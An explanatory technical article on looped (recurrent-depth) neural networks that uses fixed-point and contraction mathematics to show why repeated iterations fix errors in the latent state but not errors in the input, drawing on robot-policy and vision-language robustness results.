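# Why recurrent latent reasoning can amplify input perturbations instead of damping them

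## What is recurrent latent reasoning, and what would it mean for it to damp an error?

In recurrent latent reasoning, a neural network computes an answer by repeatedly applying the same block of layers to a set of hidden numbers, without writing the intermediate steps as text. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) reported in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* that a robot policy with such a loop failed under image noise that two policies without one withstood. Changing the number of iterations barely changed how strongly the policy amplified a disturbance in its camera images.

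A looped network stores one block of layers and runs it several times, so it computes more without taking up more memory, whereas a standard network stores separate weights for every layer and runs each layer once. The Universal Transformer proposed this looped design in 2018, and by November 2026 it had reached commercial products. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the Chinese laboratory Z.ai on its new looped model, GLM-5.4, and Thinking Machines Lab on its own, Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token (a word or piece of a word). GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters and runs its repeated block twice, according to Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. The looped models that researchers have examined closely are far smaller, mostly between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters.

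### One pass through a looped model

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has an encoder called the prelude, a repeated core called the recurrent block, and a decoder called the coda. A lot of later work uses the same layout.

The encoder's two layers first turn the text into an encoded input, a vector of 5,280 numbers for each token. The model then draws a random starting latent state of the same shape. The core joins the latent state and the encoded input, compresses the pair back to 5,280 numbers per token with a learned matrix, and runs the result through four layers. The output is the next latent state, which goes back into the core with the same encoded input. After the last iteration, two decoder layers convert the latent state into probabilities for the next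 token. Huginn stores eight layers, but 32 iterations give it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The user can change the number of iterations, $K$. Geiping and colleagues drew $K$ at random during training, with an average near 32, so that the model would work over a range of depths. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes looped models in general with the same three blocks and treats the loop count as a way to control how much computation the model uses.

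Huginn receives its encoded input at every iteration, but some looped models receive it only once. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, named the two designs re-read loops and carry loops. Write $z_k$ for the latent state after $k$ iterations and $x$ for the encoded input. A re-read loop computes

$$z_{k+1} = f(z_k, x),$$

while a carry loop computes

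$$z_{k+1} = f(z_k), \qquad z_0 = x.$$

In a carry loop, everything the model retains about the prompt after the first step has to survive inside the latent state. Supplying the input again at each step goes by the name of input injection, or recall. Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight models, four of them versions of Ouro:

| Model | Kind of loop | Iterations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters) | carry | 4, fixed |
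| LoopUS (1.7 billion) | carry | up to 20, with a learned stopping rule |
| Parcae (1.3 billion) | re-read | random, mean 8 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | random, mean 16 |
| Huginn (3.5 billion) | re-read | random, mean 32 |

The robot policy that failed under noise, RD-VLA, also uses a re-read loop. Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (*Recurrent-Depth VLA*, 2026) based its design on Huginn's. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The laboratories' descriptions of GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini that Willison quotes do not specify which kind of loop those models use.

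Geiping and colleagues justified injection by analogy with gradient descent, which minimises a function by taking small downhill steps. If the function depends on some data, each step has to use the data. A loop that received the data only at the start would reach an answer that depended on its starting point.

Whether injection improves accuracy is less clear. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained matched models of 730 million parameters with and without it. In the Huginn-style design, injection raised the score by 6.63 points on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, but lowered it by 3.60 points on the mathematics test MATH500. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) tried several forms of injection, and on its newly tested models the only differences clearly distinguishable from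 zero were losses in accuracy. Developers still build models with and without injection, and *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) includes a four-iteration model of each kind. All these comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they don't show how injection affects an error.

### The basic terms, with one number

The terms for describing errors in a loop come from the mathematics of repeated functions, and a latent state with a single number is enough to introduce them. Let the update be $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + x$, with input $x = 3$.

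A *fixed point* is a latent state that the update leaves unchanged. Here it is 6, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. Starting from 0, the loop produces 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, getting closer to 6 each time. In Huginn, Geiping and colleagues found that the states of many tokens also converge to a fixed point, but others fall into orbits or drift steadily in one direction.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The states 2 and 10 are 8 apart, and one update sends them to 4 and 8, which are 4 apart. The Lipschitz constant in the latent state is therefore 0.5. An update whose constant is below one is a *contraction*, which moves any two states closer together. With 1.5 in place of 0.5, the same two states would be 12 apart after one update, so the update would not be a contraction.

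Two derivatives describe one update. The *state Jacobian*, $J_z$, gives the response of the next state to a small change in the current state, and here it equals 0.5. The *input Jacobian*, $J_x$, gives the response of the next state to a small change in the input. Here it equals 1, so raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the next state by 0.1. In a real model, both Jacobians are large matrices. The *input sensitivity*, $S_K$, is the derivative of the latent state after $K$ iterations with respect to the input, and it depends on both Jacobians.

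The *spectral radius* of a matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue. For a single number it is simply the absolute value, 0.5 in the example, and a value below one at a fixed point means that small errors in the state eventually die out. "Eventually" matters once the state has more than one component. Take the state Jacobian

$$J_z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This update still has a spectral radius of 0.5, but an error of size 1 in the second component grows about tenfold in one iteration and does not fall below its original size until the eighth. A model that stops after four iterations would pass the decoder an error five times the original size. The update is therefore not a contraction in Euclidean distance, even though its errors vanish in the long run.

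The *margin* is how far the latent state can move before the decoded answer changes. If the decoder outputs "yes" for any state above 5 and the state sits at 6, the margin is 1. An error that lowers the state by 0.9 doesn't change the answer, but one that lowers it by 1.1 does.

### Which error, and where to look for it

An error can enter a loop as a *state perturbation*, which changes the latent state, or as an *input perturbation*, which changes the model's input. If an error changes the state in the example from 6 to 7, the following iterations give 6.5, 6.25 and so on, back towards 6. If the input is 3.5 instead of 3, a re-read loop receives 3.5 at every iteration and never receives the correct value.

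This distinction affects how to interpret a robustness test. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state of a re-read loop, the encoded prompt stayed intact and the loop read it again at the next step. In a carry loop, the starting state is the encoded prompt, so adding noise to it damages the input. Image noise in a robot's camera is an input perturbation in either design because it passes through the encoder before the loop begins.

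Perturbations also differ in how the experimenter picks them. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, and its strength is the standard deviation, $\sigma$. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change within a budget, $\varepsilon$, which usually caps the change to any one pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for this perturbation by repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trimming the total change back to the budget.

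An attack can move an output much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose an output adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01. Random errors of typical size 0.1 mostly cancel, and the output moves by about 0.1. If an attacker keeps every error at size 0.1 but chooses its sign to raise the output, the output rises by 10. Withstanding random noise is therefore weak evidence of withstanding an attack. Trinh and colleagues also caution that failure under PGD indicates a small margin in how a policy uses its images, and does not show that the same perturbation would work on a physical robot.

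One can measure damping by comparing the latent states, outputs or task success of the clean and perturbed runs, and these measures may disagree. A latent state that has nearly stopped moving does not guarantee a stable output. Olszowiec and colleagues found that latent states settled for 98 to 100 per cent of tokens in re-read loops, but Huginn's most likely next token still changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token along the way. Those runs had no added noise, so they show only that the latent state and the output can differ in stability.

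Larger changes in a policy's outputs also do not always mean more failed tasks. Trinh and colleagues compared RD-VLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with no reasoning step, and DeepThinkVLA, which writes its reasoning as text. Under the same image noise, DeepThinkVLA's actions changed about three times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. DeepThinkVLA still completed 92.7 per cent of its tasks and OpenVLA-OFT 89.0 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A robot can take a somewhat different path and still put the object in the basket. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) accordingly measures changes in another robot policy's latent representations separately from its task success under noise and blur.

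### Why an amplification ratio needs its norms

The *amplification ratio* is the size of the change in output divided by the size of the perturbation. Measuring either size requires a norm, a rule for turning many numbers into one. Trinh and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the change in the robot's action and divide it by $\sigma$ for Gaussian noise or by $\varepsilon$ for PGD. For RD-VLA, the ratio is 4.61 under Gaussian noise and about 49 under PGD.

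The denominators of both figures describe a single pixel, so neither figure means that the policy enlarges the total error in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ has a Euclidean length of about 78 across all of them. RD-VLA's actions changed by 0.922 on average under noise of that strength, so using Euclidean length for both the noise and the action change would give a ratio of about 0.012. The same measurement is therefore amplification by a factor of 4.6 when divided by $\sigma$, but shrinkage by a factor of more than 80 when divided by the length of the noise across the whole image.

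Comparisons between policies are more reliable, because when the images, noise and action units are the same, changing the input norm multiplies every policy's ratio by the same factor. Under Gaussian noise, OpenVLA-OFT's ratio was 0.56 and RD-VLA's was about eight times as large, a difference that would remain eightfold under any image norm. But a ratio of 1 marks the boundary between damping and amplifying only if input and output share a meaningful scale.

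The amplification ratio also depends on the size of the perturbation. When Trinh and colleagues attacked DeepThinkVLA with a single gradient step, raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 roughly doubled the change in its actions, and task success fell from 86.2 to 25.8 per cent. The ratio nevertheless dropped from 66.6 to 8.2, because its denominator grew sixteenfold. Judged by the ratio alone, the policy would seem more robust to the stronger attack.

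### Two intuitions about loops and errors

One might expect a loop that converges to absorb errors, because such loops can reach the same behavior from different starting states. Geiping and colleagues restarted Huginn from several random states and saw the same patterns of movement each time, a property known as path independence. Ma (2026) makes the general point in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that the closer the recurrent states come to fixed points, the less the path to them matters. This evidence concerns the starting state, so it does not establish that repeated refinement would also remove the effect of noise in an input image.

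Some robot results encourage that expectation. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) describes the latent reasoning in its policy, AVA-VLA, as a bottleneck that filters out visual noise, and reports 91.4 per cent success under altered lighting, against 82.3 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. But the policy scored 85.1 per cent without its reinforcement-learning stage, so most of the advantage came with that training. The policy in *Latent Reasoning VLA* also kept a higher success rate under noise and blur than a baseline without latent reasoning. Both comparisons are between whole policies, so it is hard to tell how much the repetition itself contributed.

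The second intuition, that a deeper loop should compound errors, holds for some loops but not all. If one iteration multiplies an error by $L$, then $K$ iterations should multiply it by $L^K$. With $L = 1.2$, four iterations would roughly double an error and twelve would make it nearly nine times as large. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a related failure called latent overthinking, in which noisy updates overwrite correct intermediate deductions and later iterations struggle to recover them. Liu's remedy was a connection that retains useful earlier states. With it, a small model kept improving on hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps.

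If the loop damps an error, the change in output should shrink as the number of iterations $K$ increases. If the loop compounds the error, the change should grow geometrically. The nearly constant ratio that Trinh and colleagues measured in RD-VLA fits neither prediction.

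## Why does a loop that converges not remove an error in its input?

Starting from 0, the one-number update $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + x$ converges to 6 with the correct input of 3, as before, and to 7 with an input of 3.5. The gap between the two runs grows from 0.5 after the first iteration to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, and approaches 1, twice the error in the input. More iterations can't bring the second run back to 6, because its only input is 3.5, and 7 is the correct answer for that input.

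### How the error adds up

Applying the chain rule to a re-read loop, $z_{k+1} = f(z_k, x)$, shows how the input sensitivity builds up from one iteration to the next:

$$S_{k+1} = J_z S_k + J_x.$$

The first term passes on the error that is already in the state, and the second adds the error that arrives with the input at this iteration. Suppose for now that both Jacobians stay the same from one iteration to the next, which is exactly true of a linear update and roughly true near a fixed point. If the starting state does not depend on the input, as with Huginn's random start, then $S_0 = 0$ and the recursion unrolls to

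$$S_K = (I + J_z + J_z^2 + \dots + J_z^{K-1})\,J_x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term is one arrival of the same error. The copy that entered at the last iteration counts in full, the copy before it has passed through one further update, and the oldest has passed through $K-1$ of them. A contraction shrinks the old copies, but a new one of full size arrives every time.

In a carry loop, the input enters once, as the starting state, so $J_x = 0$ and $S_0 = I$. The recursion then reduces to $S_K = J_z^K$, or $a^K$ when the state is a single number with multiplier $a$.

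To sum the re-read series, multiply it by $I - J_z$. All the middle terms cancel, leaving $(I - J_z)S_K = (I - J_z^K)J_x$. When the spectral radius of $J_z$ is below one, $J_z^K$ shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, and the sensitivity tends to

$$S_\infty = (I - J_z)^{-1} J_x.$$

We can also derive the same limit without iterating the loop. A fixed point satisfies $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $S_\infty = J_z S_\infty + J_x$, and solving for $S_\infty$ gives the same inverse. The iteration count does not appear in this derivation, so we should not expect it to matter once the loop has settled.

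Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved that the two routes agree for smooth re-read loops in general. This needs proof because the Jacobians in a nonlinear loop change as the state moves. Labovich splits the sum at some late iteration. Copies of the error that entered before the split pass through all the later Jacobians, which shrink them towards zero. Copies that entered after it pass only through Jacobians close to those at the fixed point, so their sum approaches the inverse above. The final sensitivity therefore depends on the derivatives at the fixed point, not on the path the state took to reach it.

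Derivatives describe very small errors. For an error of any size $\varepsilon$, let $L_z$ and $L_x$ be the Lipschitz constants of one update in the state and in the input. After the first iteration the clean and perturbed states are at most $L_x\varepsilon$ apart. Every later iteration multiplies the gap by at most $L_z$ and adds at most another $L_x\varepsilon$, so after $K$ iterations the gap is at most

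$$L_x\,\frac{1 - L_z^K}{1 - L_z}\,\varepsilon.$$

If $L_z$ is below one, this stays at or below $L_x\varepsilon/(1 - L_z)$ however long the loop runs. But the constants must hold everywhere the two runs go, which requires much more than a small derivative at one point.

### The scalar case

With a single number as the state, the update is $z_{k+1} = a z_k + b x$ from $z_0 = 0$, and the sensitivity is $b(1 - a^K)/(1 - a)$. Setting $b = 1$ gives these values:

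| $a$ | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=12$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.9995 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.44 | 5.70 | 7.18 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.6665 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 4.64 | 11.44 | 21.38 | none |

The loops with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$ are both contractions, and both end with a gain above one, but the sensitivity levels off much sooner at $a = 0.5$. Going from four iterations to twelve raises it by less than 7 per cent at $a = 0.5$ and more than doubles it at $a = 0.9$. Coming within 1 per cent of the limit takes 7 iterations at $a = 0.5$ and 44 at $a = 0.9$. A loop that retains most of its previous state settles slowly and ends up with a large gain because old copies of the error fade slowly.

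When $a$ is negative, an increase in the state lowers the next state. Each old copy of the error therefore partly cancels the new one, and the sensitivity runs 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 on its way to 0.667. This is the only row in which the loop reduces the error below its size after one iteration. The norm bound uses the size of $a$ and ignores its sign, so it allows a gain of 2, three times the true gain.

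A converged re-read loop should thus show a flat curve in $K$, and the nearly constant ratio that Trinh and colleagues measured in RD-VLA has that shape. Flatness alone is not evidence of how strongly a loop amplifies. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 100$, the curve is exactly as flat as in the first row but levels off at 200. The state Jacobian determines how soon the curve flattens, and the input Jacobian can move the whole curve up or down. If the update barely depends on the previous state, with $a$ near zero, the curve is flat from the first iteration because each iteration computes nearly the same result.

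*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) uses the same sum to explain the size of the state itself. If every iteration adds a constant 2, a loop that keeps half of its previous state settles at 4, and one that keeps nine tenths settles at 20. The factor $1/(1-a)$ multiplies everything that is added at every iteration, including both the correct part of the input and the error. In the opening example, an error that was one sixth of the correct input therefore ended as one sixth of the correct state.

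The error accumulates so efficiently because it is identical at every iteration. If the loop instead received a fresh, independent random error each time, many of the errors would cancel. At $a = 0.9$, their typical total would be about 2.3 times the size of one error, compared with 10 times for a constant error. When an encoder runs only once, before the loop starts, as Huginn's does, any error in its output is constant across iterations.

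### What contraction does erase

Unlike an error in the input, an error in the starting state of a re-read loop dies out whenever the spectral radius of $J_z$ is below one, because each iteration multiplies the error by $J_z$ and no iteration adds it again. Labovich proved that, under the same conditions, the effect of the starting state goes to zero while the effect of the input tends to a finite value that is generally not zero. Huginn's path independence is evidence that the effect of the starting state vanishes, but a loop that magnified every input error a hundredfold could be path independent too.

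By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to that point geometrically from any start. *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* (Lohmiller and Slotine, 1998) is the standard reference for the modern form of the theory, which concerns whether any two trajectories of a system approach each other. Both trajectories must belong to the same system with the same input. An error in the input changes the update itself, so the clean and perturbed runs are trajectories of different systems and converge to different fixed points.

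*Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, bounds how far the equilibrium of a continuous-time contracting system moves when its input changes. Let $c$ be the rate at which the system contracts, and let $\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of its dynamics in the input. Then the equilibrium moves by at most $\ell/c$ times the change in the input. In a loop, $1 - L_z$ takes the place of $c$ and $L_x$ takes the place of $\ell$, which gives the familiar $L_x/(1 - L_z)$. Stronger contraction lowers this bound, but only to $L_x$, which it reaches when $L_z = 0$ and the loop settles in one iteration. When control theorists call a contracting system robust to disturbances, they mean that its response stays within a bound of this kind, not that the disturbance disappears.

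Bullo and colleagues also treat inputs that keep changing while the system runs. The state then lags behind the moving equilibrium by a distance that is eventually at most $\ell/c^2$ times the speed at which the input changes. This lag does not arise in a loop like Huginn's, which holds its encoded input fixed while it computes one answer.

In a carry loop, the input is the starting state, so contraction erases the input along with any error in it. The update $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k$ takes every starting value toward 0, which removes the difference between 3 and 3.5 but also the difference between 3 and 300. Labovich proved that when a carry loop converges to a fixed point with spectral radius below one, its sensitivity to the input vanishes exponentially. A nonlinear carry loop may have several fixed points, so the one it reaches can still preserve some information about the input. For almost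 all settings of the weights, however, these fixed points are isolated, and the input can only affect which one the loop reaches, because the weights determine where they are.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Labovich trained small looped transformers to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd. After training on 32-bit strings, the carry loops solved none of the 512-bit test strings in any configuration. Labovich argues that a longer string changes the dimension of the state, and with it the list of fixed points, so the selection learned in training does not transfer. On chess and sudoku, where the board size is fixed, some carry loops reached non-trivial accuracy, though the best re-read loops did better on the hard problems.

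These theorems concern the limit of many iterations, but a practical carry loop can stop long before that. Ouro, for example, runs only four iterations. If each iteration multiplied the difference between two prompts by 0.9, about 66 per cent of that difference would remain after four, and so would the same share of an error in the input.

### A published bound with no iteration count in it

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the fixed-point bound for a loop designed to defend against attacks. The system builds on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its image features with text features for each class name. In each iteration, the current text features generate extra inputs for the image encoder, and the resulting image features, which are the latent state, then adjust the text. This is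 a re-read loop because the image encoder processes the same picture, attacked or not, at each iteration.

Their proof takes three steps. Let $q$ be the Lipschitz constant of one full iteration in the image features, and let $z^*$ and $\tilde z^*$ be the fixed points for the clean picture and for the picture with perturbation $\delta$. Each fixed point equals its own update. Moving the state from $z^*$ to $\tilde z^*$ changes the output of an update by at most $q\,\|\tilde z^* - z^*\|$, and changing the picture adds at most $L_x\|\delta\|$. So

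$$\|\tilde z^* - z^*\| \le q\,\|\tilde z^* - z^*\| + L_x\|\delta\|, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|\tilde z^* - z^*\| \le \frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|.$$

Liu and colleagues interpret this as the property that makes the loop safe to repeat. It is safe in the sense that the error cannot grow without limit, but repeating the loop does not tighten the bound.

On pictures from a texture-recognition dataset, they estimated $q$ at about 0.0001. They note that these are local estimates from pairs of successive states and do not guarantee the same value for every picture. If the estimate is right, $1/(1-q)$ is about 1.0001, so the loop adds almost nothing to the error that a single pass lets through and removes almost none of it.

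Their accuracy figures fit this account. On attacked pictures, the system was right 38.5 per cent of the time before the first update and 54.5 per cent after both one and two updates. The initial gain of 16 points must have come from the adjusted text, because the image features started within about two millionths of their fixed point, too close for their settling to explain it. Under an attack with four times the budget, accuracy was 45.98 per cent with one iteration and 46.69 with three, which took nearly three times as long. Averaging over randomly altered copies of the picture helped far more, raising accuracy under the same stronger attack from 10.26 per cent with one copy to 47.34 with 32. Liu and colleagues also trained the system on attacked pictures, so very little of its robustness can be due to repetition.

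### What the eigenvalues leave out

The spectral radius decides whether the re-read series converges, but it doesn't decide how large the limit is. Return to the state Jacobian whose spectral radius was 0.5,

$$J_z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the input add directly to the state, so that $J_x = I$. By analogy with the scalar case one would expect a gain of $1/(1 - 0.5) = 2$. The actual limit is

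$$(I - J_z)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 40 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A constant input error of size 1 in the second component moves the first component by 40.

The series shows where the 40 comes from. With this matrix, a single error in the second component of the state causes a temporary surge in the first: 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.125 and so on down to zero. An error in the input starts a new surge at every iteration. The overlapping surges add up to 10 after two iterations, 27.5 after four and 38.6 after eight, and the total stays near 40 from then on.

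Buehlmaier uses a similar matrix, with 0.9 on the diagonal and 5 above it. Putting that matrix into the formula for a constant input error gives an entry of 500.

The Lipschitz constant errs in the other direction, by overstating sensitivity. In Euclidean distance it is about 10 for the matrix above, so the norm bound grows roughly tenfold with every iteration while the true sensitivity levels off. If the norm instead weights the second component 100 times as heavily as the first, the same update becomes a contraction with a constant of about 0.55. A norm that makes the update a contraction exists whenever the spectral radius is below one, and Labovich's proof relies on this fact. But in the new norm, an input error of size 1 in the second component counts as 100, and the bound on the first component is about 223. Although correct, this bound is more than five times the true value and far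 above 2. Contraction therefore means little for robustness unless the norm measures errors in a way that matters for the task.

Most language models are structurally prone to this problem because they use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Buehlmaier proved that the eigenvalues of the loop's state Jacobian are then those of each token's own block, the part that describes how a token's state affects itself. The influence of one token on another doesn't change them. The two-by-two example has this structure if its second component belongs to an earlier token and its first to a later one. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would leave both eigenvalues at 0.5 but turn the 40 into 4,000. A spectral radius below 1 is therefore not evidence about how an error in one token spreads to later tokens. The influence between tokens was fairly small in Buehlmaier's models,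 at about a fifth of the block's total strength, but those models were tiny and had random weights.

A state error in a transformer block can temporarily grow far more than in the two-by-two example. Buehlmaier scaled the state and the input down until the block's normalisation layers became extremely sensitive, then disturbed the state. Some disturbances grew by a factor of up to 147 over the next eight iterations, yet every disturbed run returned to its original fixed point.

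### Loops that do not contract

With $a = 1.1$, old copies of the error grow while each iteration adds a new one, and the sensitivity reaches 21 after twelve iterations. The formula $1/(1-a)$ still gives a finite value, −10, but this is the sensitivity of a fixed point that the loop doesn't approach. For an input of 3, that fixed point is −30, and a run that starts anywhere else moves away from it. In higher dimensions, as Labovich explains, almost every state near such a fixed point eventually leaves its neighbourhood. Anyone who computes $(I - J_z)^{-1}J_x$ for a trained model must first check that the loop converges, because the inverse can exist even when the series diverges.

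Some loops neither settle nor run away. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, observed looped transformers that often circled within a small region of the latent space for certain inputs. An eigenvalue such as −1.2 can start this behaviour, because the state then overshoots the fixed point by a little more each time. Their remedy blends each update with the previous state,

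$$z_{k+1} = \eta f(z_k, x) + (1 - \eta)\,z_k,$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the multiplier of −1.2 becomes −0.1 and the loop settles quickly. Movahedi and colleagues proved that a small enough $\eta$ works near any fixed point whose eigenvalues all have a real part below one, and that the blending leaves the fixed points where they were.

This technique, called damping, can make a loop converge much better, but it does not make the fixed point less sensitive to errors in the input. Blending changes the state Jacobian to $\eta J_z + (1-\eta)I$ and the input Jacobian to $\eta J_x$. Substituting these into the limit gives $[\eta(I - J_z)]^{-1}\,\eta J_x$, and $\eta$ cancels. In the scalar example with $b = 1$, the fixed point responds to the input with a gain of about 0.45 whatever the value of $\eta$.

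Exponential growth cannot go on for long in most real networks, because normalisation layers and squashing functions limit the size of the numbers. Buehlmaier gives a bound for loops that keep a fraction $\rho$ of the previous state and add a block's output of size at most $B$. After $K$ steps, the state's norm is at most $\rho^K\|z_0\| + B(1 - \rho^K)/(1 - \rho)$. Two runs from the same start therefore end up at most about $2B/(1-\rho)$ apart, however much their inputs differ. This keeps the difference from growing without limit, but a difference well below the bound can still make the answer wrong.

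A bounded state also need not settle. In Buehlmaier's random networks, one or two initialisations in ten were still moving around a bounded orbit after 20,000 iterations. With $\rho = 0.9$, the share rose to 29 per cent in the widest networks. Such a loop has no limiting sensitivity that we could compute, and the distance between a clean and a perturbed run can depend on when the model stops.

A small example shows growth and saturation together. Let

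$$z_{k+1} = \tanh(1.5\,z_k + x), \qquad z_0 = 0,$$

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With the correct input $x = 0$, the state stays at 0. An input error of 0.001 brings it to 0.008 after four iterations, 0.049 after eight and 0.25 after twelve, which is nearly the pure exponential growth of a linear loop. Then the squashing takes over. By the twentieth iteration the state is at about 0.855, and it settles at 0.859. The error has grown 859-fold.

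From about the twentieth iteration, a plot of this loop's amplification against $K$ is as flat as a contraction's. A test must vary the size of the error to distinguish the two. In a linear contraction, an error 100 times as large moves the state 100 times as far. In this loop, raising the error from 0.001 to 0.1 changes the final state only from 0.859 to 0.894, so the amplification ratio falls from 859 to about 9.

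If the error is −0.001 instead, the state settles at −0.859. The loop now has two stable fixed points, each with its own *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that lead to it. Changing the input moves the boundary between the basins, from near −0.002 when $x = 0.001$ to near 0.002 when $x = -0.001$. The starting state of 0 is above the boundary in the first case and below it in the second, so an input change of 0.002 moves the answer by more than 1.7.

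The derivative at either fixed point does not show this. Once the state has settled near 0.859, the formula $(I - J_z)^{-1}J_x$ gives a gain of about 0.43, so the loop reduces any further small error by more than half. But the formula describes only how one fixed point moves as the input changes, not a switch to another. Labovich gives a similar caveat about stability conditions in general, which establish that nearby states converge but not how far the basin extends.

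A carry loop can correct some errors perfectly and magnify others because its fixed points have separate basins. If the input in the example sets the starting state instead of being injected, the loop becomes $z_{k+1} = \tanh(1.5\,z_k)$ with $z_0 = x$. Inputs of 0.001 and 0.5 both end at 0.859, so the large difference between them disappears, but inputs of 0.001 and −0.001, which are much closer together, end at opposite fixed points. Such a loop's robustness depends on how far typical inputs lie from a boundary between basins.

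These jumps cannot occur if the Lipschitz constant $L_z$ is below one across the whole region that the state can reach. Each input then has one fixed point, which moves by at most $L_x/(1 - L_z)$ times the change in the input. A spectral radius below one at the state where a particular run settled does not guarantee this.

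## Could a loop that never amplified anything still be useful?

A loop that never amplified anything could still be useful for any task whose right answer changes no faster than the input, such as averaging two numbers. In many other tasks, a small change in the input requires a large change in the answer, so a loop has to amplify that change to be correct. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) proved in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* which functions of the input a converging re-read loop can compute. They argue that such a loop often becomes more sensitive to its input with more iterations because its answers are becoming correct.

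### A loop that divides

One of their examples computes $1/x$ without dividing. Its update is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - h(x z_k - 1),$$

where the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and $h$ is a fixed step size in the same range. The state stops changing only when $xz = 1$, so the fixed point is $1/x$. Each iteration multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $1 - hx$, which is below one, so the loop converges from any start.

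From $z_0 = 0$, the state after $k$ iterations is $(1 - (1-hx)^k)/x$. For $x = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$, the correct answer is 10, and the state and its slope in $x$ develop like this:

| Iterations | State | Slope in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.01 | −8.6 |
| 20 | 6.42 | −26 |
| 50 | 9.23 | −72 |
| 100 | 9.94 | −96 |
| Limit | 10 | −100 |

After one iteration the state is 0.5 for every input, so no input error can change it, but 0.5 is the wrong answer for every $x$ in the range. With more iterations, the state's slope with respect to $x$ at $x = 0.1$ approaches −100, because that is the slope of $1/x$ there. An input error of 0.001 eventually shifts the answer by about 0.1. Stopping after ten iterations would cut the shift to less than a tenth of that but leave the answer wrong by 6.

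The loop also settles more slowly where the answer is steeper. At $x = 1$, where the final slope is −1, it takes 7 iterations to come within 1 per cent of the answer. At $x = 0.1$ it takes 90, and at $x = 0.01$, where the slope is −10,000, it takes 919.

### Which functions a converging loop can compute

Liu and colleagues call an update *regular* if it meets two conditions. For each input, the update must be a contraction in the state, with a rate $\mu(x)$ below one that may vary continuously with the input. For each fixed state, it must be Lipschitz in the input, with a constant that grows at most linearly with the size of the state. The division loop meets both conditions, with $\mu(x) = 1 - hx$ and an input constant of $h|z|$.

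A function is *locally Lipschitz* if every point in its domain has a neighbourhood in which some finite Lipschitz constant holds. For example, $1/x$ is locally Lipschitz on the positive numbers, even though it gets arbitrarily steep near zero and so no single constant works for the whole domain. A function that jumps at a point in its domain is not locally Lipschitz.

Liu and colleagues proved that for every locally Lipschitz function, there is a regular update whose fixed point equals the function at every input. They also proved the converse, that the fixed point of any regular update is a locally Lipschitz function of the input.

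The first proof builds the update explicitly. If $F(x)$ is the right answer, let

$$f(z, x) = z + \varepsilon(x)\,(F(x) - z),$$

so that each iteration moves the state a fraction $\varepsilon(x)$ of the way to the answer. The proof makes $\varepsilon(x)$ so small where $F$ is steep that $\varepsilon(x)$ and $\varepsilon(x)F(x)$ both have finite Lipschitz constants over the whole domain. A single update then responds only moderately to the input, and the steepness emerges over many iterations.

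The converse uses the error bound for contractions from the previous section. In any region where $\mu(x)$ stays below some fixed number less than one, the bound limits how quickly the fixed point can change with $x$. Together, such regions cover the domain. This rate of change can grow without limit only where $\mu(x)$ approaches one, as it does in the division loop when $x$ approaches zero.

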